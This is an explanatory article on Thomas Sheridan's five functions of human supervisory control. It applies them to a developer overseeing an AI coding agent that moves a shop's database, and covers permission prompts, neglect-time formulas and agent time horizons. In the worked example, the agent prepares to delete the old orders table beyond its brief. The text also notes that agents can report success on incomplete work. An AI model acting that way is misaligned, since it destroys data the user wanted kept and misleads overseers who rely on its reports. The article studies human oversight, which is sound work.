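# The Five Functions of a Human Supervisor: Planning, Teaching, Monitoring, Intervening and Learning

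## What does a person do when a machine does the work?

In supervisory control, a person called the supervisor sets a machine's goals, watches it and makes adjustments, while a computer controls the machine from moment to moment. An airline pilot using autopilot works this way, as does a programmer who gives a task to an AI system. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring progress, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from what happened for next time. The supervisor is responsible for the instructions the machine receives and for correcting it.

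### Manual control, supervisory control and full automation

Under manual control, a person directs each movement of the machine with a steering wheel, lever or joystick. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, places this kind of control, without any automated help, at one extreme of the ways to control a robot and supervisory control at the other. Under supervisory control, the user and the robot exchange commands and feedback at a very high level, and the robot needs substantial intelligence of its own. Full automation goes a step further, and nobody has the job of watching or correcting the machine.

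The standard definition of supervisory control relies on the idea of a control loop. An autopilot measures the aircraft's altitude, compares it with the altitude the pilot has chosen, moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference, and measures again. The pilot could do all of this by hand. When the autopilot does it, the computer "closes the loop", and the pilot only chooses the altitude and changes it now and then. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, uses this idea in its strict definition of supervisory control. One or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a loop through sensors, effectors (the parts that act on the world) and the task's surroundings.

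Their broad sense drops the requirement of a closed loop and includes any computer that makes a complex translation between the person and the process. The computer may condense many readings into one display, or turn one command into many detailed actions without checking their results along the way. In the strict case, but not the broad one, the computer can respond to new information by itself, with only a blanket authorization from the supervisor. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a supervisor may not be able to tell which is happening, because she sees and acts only through the computer.

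The term comes from an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directives, and staff turn them into detailed actions. The staff also collect detailed information about the results and summarize it for the manager. How involved the manager has to be depends on how capable the staff are. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan applies this to a robot subordinate. The supervisor gives the robot goals, constraints, plans, contingencies, assumptions, suggestions and orders. The robot reports accomplishments, difficulties and concerns, and sends raw sensor data if the supervisor asks for it. His examples are robots in space and under the sea, but he adds that the idea also applies to machines nearby.

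One reason to keep a human supervisor, according to Sheridan and Hennessy, is that a person must remain able to set subgoals, so a supervisory system can never be completely closed. Another is that engineers in 1984 believed people were far better than any computer at finding the best course in unusual circumstances, partly because nobody could define "best" in numbers there. Computers have improved enormously since then, but it is still difficult to write down everything one wants, and this matters a good deal in what follows.

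### The five functions

Sheridan and Hennessy attach a short definition to each function. They had process plants, vehicles and robots in mind, so the wording leans towards machinery:

- Planning is deciding what to have the computer control automatically, and when to shut it down.
- Teaching, which they call instructing, is programming those plans into the computer, so that it starts certain actions by itself or stops them when they are complete or abnormal.
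- Monitoring is watching the automatic operation, which is usually normal, to see whether it is satisfactory. It includes small adjustments to set points (the values a controller tries to hold, like the temperature on a thermostat) while automatic control continues.
- Intervening is breaking into the automatic loop, whether to stop one task and start another, to deal with an emergency by hand, or to carry out maintenance and repair.
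- Learning is drawing from experience whatever will improve later planning or any of the other functions.

The number five is a little arbitrary, since Sheridan elsewhere counted six, and the functions also feed back into one another at short, medium and long intervals. The boundary between monitoring and intervening is the easiest to miss. A plant operator who turns a set point up slightly is still monitoring, because the controller keeps running, but she intervenes if she switches the controller off and works the valve herself.

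A person can supervise even an unsophisticated machine. Sheridan and Hennessy's example of the simplest case is a lift with a human operator. The doors close automatically, but when the operator notices a passenger about to step in, she presses the "door open" button, which stops the doors and reopens them. Noticing the passenger is monitoring, and pressing the button is intervening. The engineers who wired the relays had already done nearly all the planning and teaching, so little else is left for her to do, though she presumably learns with practice how late she can press the button.

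### A larger example: moving a web service to a new database

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a given task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Researchers know most about agents that write software. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes how such agents, including Claude Code and Codex, take a task description, plan their own approach, explore the existing code, run commands and change many files. The developer, who used to write the code, increasingly directs the work and judges the result.

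Suppose a developer who looks after a small shop's website asks an agent to move its orders from an ageing database to a new one. This is an ordinary job. One of the 19 experienced developers whom Park and colleagues observed used Claude Code to move the working parts of a blog to PostgreSQL, a common database system. The shop job is also supervisory control in the strict sense. The agent runs a command, reads the output and uses it to choose the next command, so command output serves as its sensors, and commands and file changes serve as its effectors.

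The developer plans before the agent changes anything, and she can do most of this planning away from a computer. She decides that every past order must be carried over to the new database, that the shop can be offline for one hour at night, and that the old database must stay as it is until she has compared it with the new one. She also decides that the work will be finished when the site passes all its automatic tests and both databases hold the same orders.

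The developer starts teaching when she puts the plan into a form the agent can use. She writes down the goal and the limits, says where the relevant files are, and supplies a copy of the data for trial runs. The agent has to discover or guess whatever she leaves out. For example, she may know that the shop's accountant runs a monthly report straight from the old database, but not think to mention it.

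While the agent works, she reads parts of the running record of its steps. She notices that the agent is copying all the orders in one enormous batch and sends a short message asking for smaller ones, which it then uses. Her request is still monitoring, the equivalent of slightly adjusting a set point. When the agent reports that it has finished, she compares the two databases. Park and colleagues read Sheridan as counting this final check as monitoring too.

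Suppose that halfway through the job the agent prepares to delete the old table of orders to free disk space. The developer intervenes by stopping it and then either telling it to leave the table alone and continue, or finishing that step herself.

A month later the accountant's report fails. The developer works out why, and the next time she plans such a move, she starts by listing everything that reads from the database. She may also understand the agent better, including how readily it deletes things. Both count as learning in Sheridan's sense, even if the AI model has not changed.

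### Permission prompts

The developer might catch the deletion because she happened to be reading, or because the software showed her a permission prompt first. A permission prompt is an AI agent's request for the user's approval before it takes one action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a prompt shows the proposed action and then the user's options. Anthropic's documentation shows a prompt for a command that runs a project's automatic tests. The user can approve the command, approve it and all similar commands from then on, approve it and hand later approvals to an automatic reviewer, or refuse it.

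Approval prompts fit the five functions somewhat awkwardly. A "yes" lets the automatic work continue, so it resembles monitoring. A "no" is a form of intervening that can either redirect the agent or stop it. If the user types a reason, the agent receives it and continues working. If she refuses without comment in the main conversation, the agent's turn ends.

A developer can also settle some of these questions beforehand. Claude Code accepts standing rules that allow certain actions, block others, or always require a prompt. Anthropic distinguishes these rules, which the program around the model enforces, from written instructions, which influence what the agent tries to do. The shop's developer could therefore ask the agent not to delete the old table, or block the command that would delete it. But a blocking rule matches the text of a command, so it can miss the same deletion written another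 way.

How often the system asks a person for approval depends on its settings. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In recent versions, though, terminal sessions normally start in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions instead of the person. Anthropic cautions that auto mode reduces approval prompts but does not guarantee safety, and advises against using it to replace human review of sensitive operations.

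### Why the work is intermittent and mostly mental

Sheridan and Hennessy characterize the supervisor's behaviour as "intermittent more than continuous, cognitive more than perceptual-motor". Both contrasts follow from the closed loop. A driver who looks away from the road for ten seconds is in danger, because the car needs constant correction. The database agent needs the developer only at the start, when it meets something her instruction did not cover, and at the end. In between, she can read along or do something else. One developer in the study by Park and colleagues said of the agent's messages, "Sometimes I read them and sometimes I don't". These gaps also allow one person to supervise several machines, which Sheridan and Hennessy already treated as normal.

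The agent does the typing, which leaves the developer with mental work, largely judgment. She has to work out what she wants, predict how the agent will act on her instructions, and decide whether an odd line in the log is a harmless detour or the first step toward losing a database table. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a book chapter that likens supervisory control to working through "a talented assistant", puts estimating the system's state first. The operator cannot decide whether to intervene until she has assessed that state.

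That estimate is hard to make because the machine acts partly by itself and the process is complex. The supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens, and might not be able to take it all in if she were. Sheridan and Hennessy describe an ideal system that would give her only the information appropriate to the decision, in the most understandable form. It would alert her to conditions that may need attention, and suggest actions or at least show the likely results of each. A scrolling record of an agent's commands falls well short of this, because most of it is irrelevant to any one decision and the line about deleting the table looks much like the lines around it.

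### What the five functions do not measure

The five functions describe the person's work, not how independent the machine is. Monitoring and intervening mean the same for the lift and the database agent, although the two differ greatly in autonomy. Sheridan also helped to create a scale of machine independence. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined the remote control of underwater vehicles at different degrees of automation, and Wickens, Hollands and colleagues (2015), in *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, credit them with the first list of ten levels. A designer can use such levels to place a machine on a range from fully manual work to full automation.

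Autonomy affects how much work each function contains and who does it. A machine that can choose its own steps needs less detailed instructions, but its supervisor must anticipate more possible behaviour. A computer can also take over part of a function. Sheridan and Hennessy cite nuclear power plants, where electronic systems respond to extreme faults by inserting control rods and injecting coolant, while human operators take the follow-up actions and handle less threatening failures entirely themselves. Similarly, in Claude Code's auto mode, the second model takes over much of the checking of individual actions, but the developer still has to decide that the old table must survive.

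## Where did the five functions come from, and why do some lists have six?

Sheridan lists six functions when he treats noticing or explaining a failure as a separate function, and five when he includes it in monitoring. Apart from their names, the other functions have hardly changed since 1984.

### From remote control to a list

The idea of supervisory control is older than the list. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan, *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, for the comparison with managing staff. Sheridan's interest grew out of the problem of steering a distant spacecraft by hand, where someone on the ground may wait minutes or hours to see what each command did. He proposed dividing the intelligence between the ground and the spacecraft, so that the spacecraft could handle the details without waiting.

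By the end of the 1970s, engineers at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory who worked on undersea manipulators gave the human supervisor four roles: planning, ordering the machine to act, making adjustments while monitoring, and intervening to take manual control. They did not list learning as a role. The abstract of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report, from the same laboratory, mentions the relative roles of human and computer as a subject but doesn't list any functions.

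Learning appears in both of the lists from 1984. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, describes two kinds of computer. One communicates with the person in human-oriented language. The other controls the machine, and there may be many of these, possibly at the far end of a slow or delayed connection. The first computer is meant to help the person do six things: plan, teach, monitor the automatic work, "discover when it fails or completes its task", intervene, and learn from accumulated experience. So the list described both the person's job and what engineers should design their software to help with.

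The workshop report that Sheridan edited with Hennessy also came out in 1984 and lists five functions. It grew out of a two-day meeting of nine experts in Florida in February 1983, and it credits the five-step cycle to one of Sheridan's publications. Both lists were in circulation at about the same time, so the shorter one wasn't a later correction of the longer one.

### The versions side by side

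Sheridan listed six functions in at least two other places. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) combines detecting and diagnosing failures into one function, between monitoring and taking over control. Despite its publication date, the text is from the mid-1980s, and its history of the field stops in 1985. *Automation*, Sheridan's undated essay for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists diagnosing problems as a separate function and calls teaching "programming".

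His 1992 book has five functions again, which he presents as consistent across a range of systems. His 2021 handbook chapter also has five, according to *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* (2026), a wiki article that summarizes the chapter and shares its title.

| Version | Functions | Where failures belong |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan, March 1984 | Plan, teach, monitor, discover failure or completion, intervene, learn | Detection is a separate function |
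| Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984 | Plan, instruct, monitor, intervene, learn | Monitoring includes checking that operation is satisfactory; intervening includes dealing with faults |
| Sheridan, *Forty-five years*, mid-1980s | Plan, teach, monitor, detect and diagnose failures, take over, learn | Detection and diagnosis share a separate function |
| Sheridan, *Automation*, undated | Plan, program, monitor, diagnose, intervene, learn | Diagnosis is a separate function |
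| Sheridan's 1992 book | Plan, teach, monitor, intervene, learn | No separate function; intervening includes responding to abnormal conditions |
| Sheridan's 2021 chapter | Plan, teach, monitor, intervene, learn | Monitoring includes detection |

"Teaching", "instructing" and "programming" all refer to the same function. In the March 1984 report, Sheridan explains teaching as giving commands, and in *Forty-five years* the supervisor teaches the plan "in the form of a program". But "programming" suggests code, while "teaching" also covers leading a robot arm through a movement or explaining a job in plain English.

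The machines have changed far more than the list of functions. Sheridan (2016), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, describes how robots developed from nuclear-waste handling arms that a person controlled continuously into a broad range of machines that use artificial intelligence and work under human supervision. The list is still changing, and a 2026 revision for AI coding agents has seven stages.

### Noticing a failure and explaining it

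The six-function lists differ in how they treat detection (noticing that something is wrong) and diagnosis (working out what it is). The March 1984 report lists detection as a separate function, the essay lists diagnosis separately, and *Forty-five years* combines the two.

A calculation in the March 1984 report helps show how much more a diagnosis can require. Sheridan measures knowledge by how far it narrows the possible states of the world. If there are sixteen possible states and a person has no idea which one is true, her uncertainty is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If she becomes certain of one state, she gains all 4 bits. If she gives one state a probability of one half and two others a quarter each, 1.5 bits remain, so she has gained 2.5.

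Now suppose one of the sixteen states is normal operation, the other fifteen are different faults, and all sixteen are equally likely. A supervisor who learns only that something is wrong has ruled out one state, so she has gained log₂ 16 − log₂ 15, or about 0.09 bits, and needs another 3.9 to identify the fault. Real machines usually work normally, so a real alarm carries more information than this. The measure also doesn't account for what the states mean, and those 0.09 bits may be all she needs to decide to press the stop button.

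Sheridan warns that his measure captures how specific a belief is, not whether it is true. This matters especially in diagnosis, where a supervisor who is certain of the wrong fault has 4 bits of "knowledge", the same as one who is certain of the right fault. He uses a separate term, calibration, for how well one model of the world corresponds to another, such as a person's beliefs to the truth. A supervisor can therefore detect a problem promptly and settle on a precise explanation, yet be badly calibrated.

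### What counts as a monitoring failure?

Suppose the agent moving the shop's database makes a mistake and some orders never reach the new database. The developer might have been answering email when the error appeared in the agent's log. She might have read the line and taken it for a routine warning. Or she might have noticed that orders were missing, blamed the old database, and let the agent continue.

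In the five-function version, not reading the line and misreading it are both monitoring failures, because monitoring includes judging whether the work is satisfactory. The mistaken blame is harder to place. It could belong to monitoring, since the agent is still running and she is still assessing it, or to intervening, where Sheridan and Hennessy put fault management.

The six-function versions classify the same events differently. On the March 1984 list, the developer who reads every line but misses the significance of one has watched the work but failed to discover the problem. In the *Automation* essay's version, the developer who blames the old database has succeeded at monitoring but failed at diagnosis.

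This affects how people count failures and try to prevent them. A researcher who uses the five-function list may report more monitoring failures than one who uses six, even if both study the same recordings. A louder alert might help the developer who was reading email, but it wouldn't help the one who blamed the wrong database. She needs evidence about the cause, such as a comparison of the orders before and after each batch. The five-function list works well enough as long as its user says whether the supervisor missed the problem or misunderstood it.

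In March 1984 Sheridan grouped completion with failure, which makes sense for a robot that may stop moving because it has finished or because it is stuck. An AI agent can also stop and report success when the work is incomplete. The developer then has to find out whether the work is finished, although nothing has visibly gone wrong.

### Mental models and computer aids

Each function contains several smaller pieces of work. The March 1984 report breaks some of them down by looking at the mental model the supervisor needs and how a computer could help. Her mental model is an internal picture of the process, its surroundings and the objectives. The computer aid is a program that answers questions or gives advice, and it also contains a model of the process.

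One such piece of work is deciding what is wanted, which is part of planning. The mental model here concerns objectives, meaning the benefits of different kinds of performance and the limits on time, money or other resources. Sheridan's group was developing an aid that used "satisficing", which means looking for an option that is good enough on every objective instead of the best on any one. They were studying it with people who had to balance several objectives while controlling a vehicle. A similar aid for the shop's developer might show her which ways of moving the database would keep every order and limit the site's downtime to under an hour.

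Another is discovering how things work, which a supervisor needs for diagnosis. In preliminary experiments, Sheridan's group had people observe failures in a "black box", a system whose inner workings they couldn't see. The participants inferred rules and gave meanings to the vague terms in them. "Small", for instance, might apply fully to one value, partly to the next and not at all to a third. Sheridan reports that people found it natural to produce such rules, and that the rules predicted the system's responses effectively. This is encouraging for computer aids that accept rules in a supervisor's own rough terms.

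The experiments studied mental models and computer aids. Their results would be the same if diagnosis were counted as part of monitoring, so they do not show whether supervision has five functions or six.

### An analysis of tasks

The five functions are a task analysis, a description of a job as a set of smaller jobs. Sheridan identified them by considering what someone in charge of an automatic system has to do, and no experiment established that there are five. He drew the relations between person and computer as block diagrams.

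Sheridan and Hennessy consider four conditions of a plant or machine: starting and stopping, normal running, dealing with faults, and standing idle for maintenance or repair. For each condition, they mark which of the five functions are relevant. Monitoring is marked in all four. The marks are judgments of relevance, not counts of what operators did. The editors also conclude that no single or simple model of supervisory control was appropriate at that time.

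In the *Automation* essay, Sheridan compares modelling a supervisor to modelling "management", and thinks it makes little sense to expect one model of something so general. Many models instead cover separate functions, drawing on research into attention, memory, workload, decision-making and other areas of psychology. Experimental evidence therefore applies to one function at a time. Measuring how often people miss a warning light, for example, provides evidence about monitoring, but the decision to treat monitoring as one function comes before the experiment.

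A task analysis can still be poor if it leaves out something important that supervisors do, or if it draws its boundaries so vaguely that two careful observers put the same action under different functions. The five-function list has a weakness of this kind, because it is unclear where diagnosis belongs. A task analysis can also go out of date. In *Forty-five years*, Sheridan expected that supervisors would eventually only plan, set goals and teach, and he noted that AI researchers were already trying to automate some of the planning. He wrote that the last human role might be deciding what is good and what is not.

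### The four-part model of what a machine does

Sheridan also co-wrote a paper that presents a different division, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). As *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* summarizes it, the model sorts the functions that a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each class to a different degree. For example, an aircraft's ground proximity warning system recommends a single manoeuvre that the pilot is free to ignore, so it automates much of the decision but leaves the action to the pilot.

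The four classes come from a simple account of how people process information, and they help a designer decide what to automate and how far. The five functions describe the supervisor's work. In the database example, the agent reads the old tables, works out how they fit together, chooses a command and runs it, so its work covers all four classes. The developer still has to plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. If she changes a setting so that the agent must ask before it runs a command, she reduces the automation of the last class and gives herself more to monitor.

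## How do the five functions follow one another in time?

A supervisor first plans, then teaches, then monitors, but she often returns to an earlier function because of what she sees while monitoring. Sheridan and Hennessy drew these returns as three loops of different lengths.

### The three loops

The inner loop takes place within monitoring. The supervisor checks the machine's progress, makes a small adjustment such as raising a set point, and checks again with little or no delay.

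The intermediate loop goes from intervening back to teaching. After the supervisor interrupts automatic operation, she often has to give the machine corrected instructions before it can continue. The outer loop goes from learning back to planning. It usually takes longest, because what she learns has no effect until she next makes a plan.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the delays only as short, intermediate and long, but they connect the loops with the four operating modes in their matrix of functions. The table below combines their definitions of the functions with their note on the loops.

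| Operating mode | Typical work for the supervisor | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting and stopping | Planning what the computer will control and when to shut it down; instructing it to start or stop | Intermediate if minor, outer if major |
| Normal running | Monitoring and adjusting set points | Inner |
| Managing a fault during operation | Intervening to change tasks or deal with an emergency by hand | Intermediate if minor, outer if major |
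| Standing idle, maintenance or repair | Intervening to allow the work; monitoring | Not stated |

The size of a fault determines how far back in the sequence the supervisor has to go. After a minor fault she can correct the instructions and carry on, but a major one may mean that the plan was wrong. Sheridan and Hennessy do not define the boundary between minor and major faults.

The diagram also has no quick way back to planning. Suppose the shop's developer finds, halfway through the move, that the disk cannot hold both databases. She has to make a new plan within minutes, while the shop is offline. On the diagram, she can return to planning only through the outer loop, which is supposed to be slow. The three delays are therefore better read as typical than as fixed.

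### The database move by the clock

The shop's database move contains all three loops. Suppose the developer starts at 20:00 and the shop can be offline from 23:00 to midnight. The agent rehearses the move on a copy of the data from 20:40 to 21:50 and starts the real move at 23:00. The times are invented, but the events are the same as in the earlier example.

| Time | What the developer does | Function | Minutes | Loop |
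|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:00–20:25 | Decides on the goal, the limits and what counts as finished | Planning | 25 | |
| 20:25–20:40 | Writes the instruction and supplies the copy of the data | Teaching | 15 | |
| 21:10–21:14 | Reads the log and asks for smaller batches | Monitoring | 4 | Inner |
| 21:50–21:56 | Checks the result of the rehearsal | Monitoring | 6 | Inner |
| 23:00–23:04 | Watches the first batches of the real move | Monitoring | 4 | Inner |
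| 23:20–23:22 | Refuses a permission prompt to delete the old table | Intervening | 2 | Intermediate begins |
| 23:22–23:27 | Tells the agent to keep the table and free space elsewhere | Teaching | 5 | Intermediate ends |
| 23:40–23:52 | Compares the two databases | Monitoring | 12 | Inner |
| A month later, 09:00–09:40 | Works out why the accountant's report failed | Learning | 40 | Outer begins |

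The outer loop ends only when she plans another database move and starts by listing everything that reads from that database, which may never happen.

She spends 113 minutes on the job. Learning takes 40 of them (35 per cent), monitoring 26 (23 per cent), planning 25 (22 per cent), teaching 20 (18 per cent) and intervening 2 (2 per cent). Another job would give different proportions, and the functions overlap in practice, since she probably also learns something while reading the log. Time is a poor measure of importance, because the two minutes of intervening saved the old table. The 40 minutes of learning all came after midnight, so a count that stopped then would have missed them.

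The agent works for 103 minutes, and she watches it for only 8 of them. None of the five functions covers the other 95 minutes, when she is waiting or doing something else. She could use that time to supervise a second agent.

### How many machines can one person serve?

Olsen and Goodrich give a simple formula for this in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. It starts with neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without its supervisor's attention. In their model, the robot becomes less effective as time passes since the supervisor last attended to it, and neglect time ends when its effectiveness drops below the lowest level the designer has chosen to accept.

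Their example is a robot that accepts a compass direction and drives until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is roughly the time it takes to reach the next turning point. If the trees stand closer together, the same robot has a shorter neglect time. Neglect time therefore depends on the task and the chosen standard as well as the robot.

Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring the machine back to an acceptable state. Each machine then goes through a cycle in which it works alone for the neglect time and occupies the person for the interaction time. The share of her time that one machine takes up is:

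interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

The number of machines she can serve is the number of such shares that fit into all of her time:

(neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The "plus one" is the machine she is attending to while the others run. With a neglect time of 20 minutes and an interaction time of 5, each machine takes 5 minutes out of every 25, or one fifth of her time, so she can serve five. She attends to machine A at 12:00, B at 12:05, C at 12:10, D at 12:15 and E at 12:20. At 12:25 she returns to A, which has just reached the end of the 20 minutes it can work alone.

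With five machines, this schedule leaves her no free time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Four machines would keep our supervisor busy 80 per cent of the time, and three would keep her busy 60 per cent. To stay under 70 per cent, she can serve at most three machines, even if each one needs attention exactly on schedule.

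### The cost of switching

Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing that plan in a form the robot accepts. The supervisor therefore does a little monitoring, planning and teaching each time they turn to a robot.

They think the effort of understanding each new situation is probably the largest limit on how many robots one person can run, however capable the robots are. When an operator switches to a robot with a forward-facing camera, for example, she can see what is ahead of it but has to remember or look up what is beside and behind it. The adjustment is harder if the robots have different abilities. A developer who switches from the database agent to one redesigning the checkout page has to recall a different goal and set of limits before she can judge what is on the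 screen.

If this takes her two minutes per visit, the interaction time rises from 5 minutes to 7. The formula then gives 20 ÷ 7 + 1, or about 3.9, so she can serve three whole machines instead of five.

Choosing the next machine also takes effort, and the effort grows with the number of machines. Software could present the machines in strict rotation, but then urgent cases would have to wait. It could instead present whichever machine seems to need help most, but this works only if it measures need well. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot with a broken wheel. Software that ranks robots by lack of progress will keep presenting this one, even though the best course may be to abandon it.

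Since nobody can observe directly when a person is thinking about a particular robot, Olsen and Goodrich propose working backwards. They give a user more robots than she can handle and count how many, on average, are working acceptably. Rearranging the formula then gives an estimate of the interaction effort:

neglect time ÷ (number of machines − 1)

If our supervisor can keep only three of her 20-minute machines going, the estimate is 20 ÷ 2, or 10 minutes per visit. An observer who timed only her typing might have recorded 5 minutes.

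### Queues and unnoticed problems

The formula also assumes that the machines ask for help one at a time. If all five stop at 12:00, the last one waits 20 minutes before the supervisor gets to it. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an interaction time of 7 minutes and an average wait of 3, the result is 20 ÷ 10 + 1, or three machines.

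Cummings and Mitchell want every machine to stay above a minimum standard, so they add the wait to the interaction time, counting it as time in which the machine should have been getting help. A waiting machine takes up none of the supervisor's attention, so she could take on more machines if she did not mind leaving some idle. Cummings and Mitchell describe their result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many machines a person could control.

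In a test of the idea, 12 participants each supervised four simulated drones on strike missions. The drones flew by themselves, but participants had to change their plans after unexpected events. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven such events and one with thirteen. Three participants used each of the four versions of the software.

Drones waited an average of 81.5 seconds while an operator worked out the problem and sent a solution, 35.0 seconds in a queue, and 263.7 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

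When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, the predicted number of drones for the harder session fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The fall was smallest with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Participants using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

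Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalizing from their results. They also had to assume that an operator had missed a problem if she did nothing while a drone needed help, though someone who had noticed it and was thinking hard would have looked the same. And they could not separate switching time from the rest of the interaction time. Still, if unnoticed problems cause most of the waiting, faster ways of giving commands will help only a little.

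Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan had also worked on these delays in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. The formula also assumes similar machines with independent tasks, but the tasks of AI agents may affect one another. Two agents that change the same program can create problems for each other, so each agent a supervisor adds may shorten the neglect time of the rest.

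### How long can an AI agent work alone?

The best-known measure of how much an AI agent can do by itself is the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

The horizon has grown very quickly. METR estimated it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but the range of uncertainty ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according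 to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These figures measure the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs. A "one-week" task takes a person a week, but an agent might finish it in an afternoon or work on it for days, and the horizon would be the same. In the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

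The horizon isn't a neglect time either, because a supervisor who leaves an agent alone with a task at its 50% horizon should expect it to fail half the time, which few people would call acceptable. Marcus similarly objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliability. The tasks used to measure the horizon also tend to be self-contained and easy to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added more open-ended tasks, including designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful.

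Data from real work are closer to what a supervisor needs to know. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates of the share of its own research tasks that agents complete without human intervention. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Even in October, the agent failed or a person had to step in on most tasks of either length.

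A stricter standard gives much shorter times. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so it is not strictly comparable with OpenAI's own percentages. Even so, the gap between a quarter of an hour and several hours shows how much the time depends on the failure rate a supervisor will accept. These, too, are human working times, so they cannot be used directly as neglect times in the formula.

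### What longer runs do to the loops

Suppose an agent can work alone for four hours and its supervisor still needs only 5 minutes to deal with it. The formula gives 240 ÷ 5 + 1, or 49 agents. But four hours of work may take much longer to check than 20 minutes of work. If the supervisor needs an hour, the formula gives 240 ÷ 60 + 1, or five agents again. Longer runs let one person supervise more agents only if the time she spends on each run grows by a smaller factor than the length of the run.

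A supervisor can therefore handle large numbers of agents only if neglect times are very long or visits are very short. If she spends 5 minutes on each of 100 agents, every agent must work acceptably for 99 × 5 minutes, or eight and a quarter hours, before she returns, even with no time lost to switching or queues. METR spent nearly three months examining internal data at Anthropic in 2026. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that researchers there still used AI models mainly as assistants. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress, though there were signs that they would soon matter more.

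Longer runs also lengthen the loops. In the inner loop, the developer who checked after half an hour and asked for smaller batches might instead not look until the next morning, when the agent has finished copying. It is then too late for a small adjustment, and she has to either accept the result or have the agent start again. The intermediate loop involves more rework, because the agent may have spent several hours building on a mistake before she stops it.

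In the database example, the outer loop took a month because the accountant's report runs monthly. A developer with one agent might move one database in that time, but with several agents she might move twenty using the same plan. All twenty accountants would then lose their reports before she learned from the first complaint to ask who else was using the database.

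## What does planning demand of the supervisor?

The plan that left twenty accountants without their reports could have gone wrong in several ways. The developer might not have known that anyone else read the old databases. She might have known but cared more about keeping the interruption short than about the accountants. Or she might have chosen a poor method, by moving all twenty shops before the first had been through a month-end.

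In a paper published by Parker and Weisbin in the *1988 Workshop on Human-Machine Symbiotic Systems Proceedings*, Sheridan lists three demands on a supervisor: learning how the machine and the task work, finding an acceptable trade-off between conflicting aims, and working out general and contingency plans. Planning can therefore fail because the supervisor lacks understanding, has the wrong priorities or chooses a bad strategy. Sheridan classes the three demands as "off-line" activities, separate from the monitoring and control decisions made while the task is running.

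### Understanding the process

A supervisor with a good mental model can try out an action in her head before taking it. Without one, Sheridan writes, she can presumably control the process only by trial and error on the process itself. He draws on de Kleer and Seely Brown, who studied how people come to understand simple electromechanical devices. People identify the parts and their connections, work out what causes what, and then run the result as a mental simulation. The simulation has to be free of contradictions, agree with the facts, and hold in a wide range of situations.

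The shop developer's model did well on the first two requirements. It contained the website, the old database and the new one, and it correctly predicted that the site would work after the move. It failed the third because it left out the accountant, whose report mattered only at the end of the month.

The developer would have learned more by asking what else might stop working if the old database disappeared than by testing the website further. More test orders would not have revealed the gap, and each success would have made her more confident in an incomplete model. Sheridan cites Rouse's finding that people searching for a fault look for evidence that confirms their idea and pay little attention to evidence against it.

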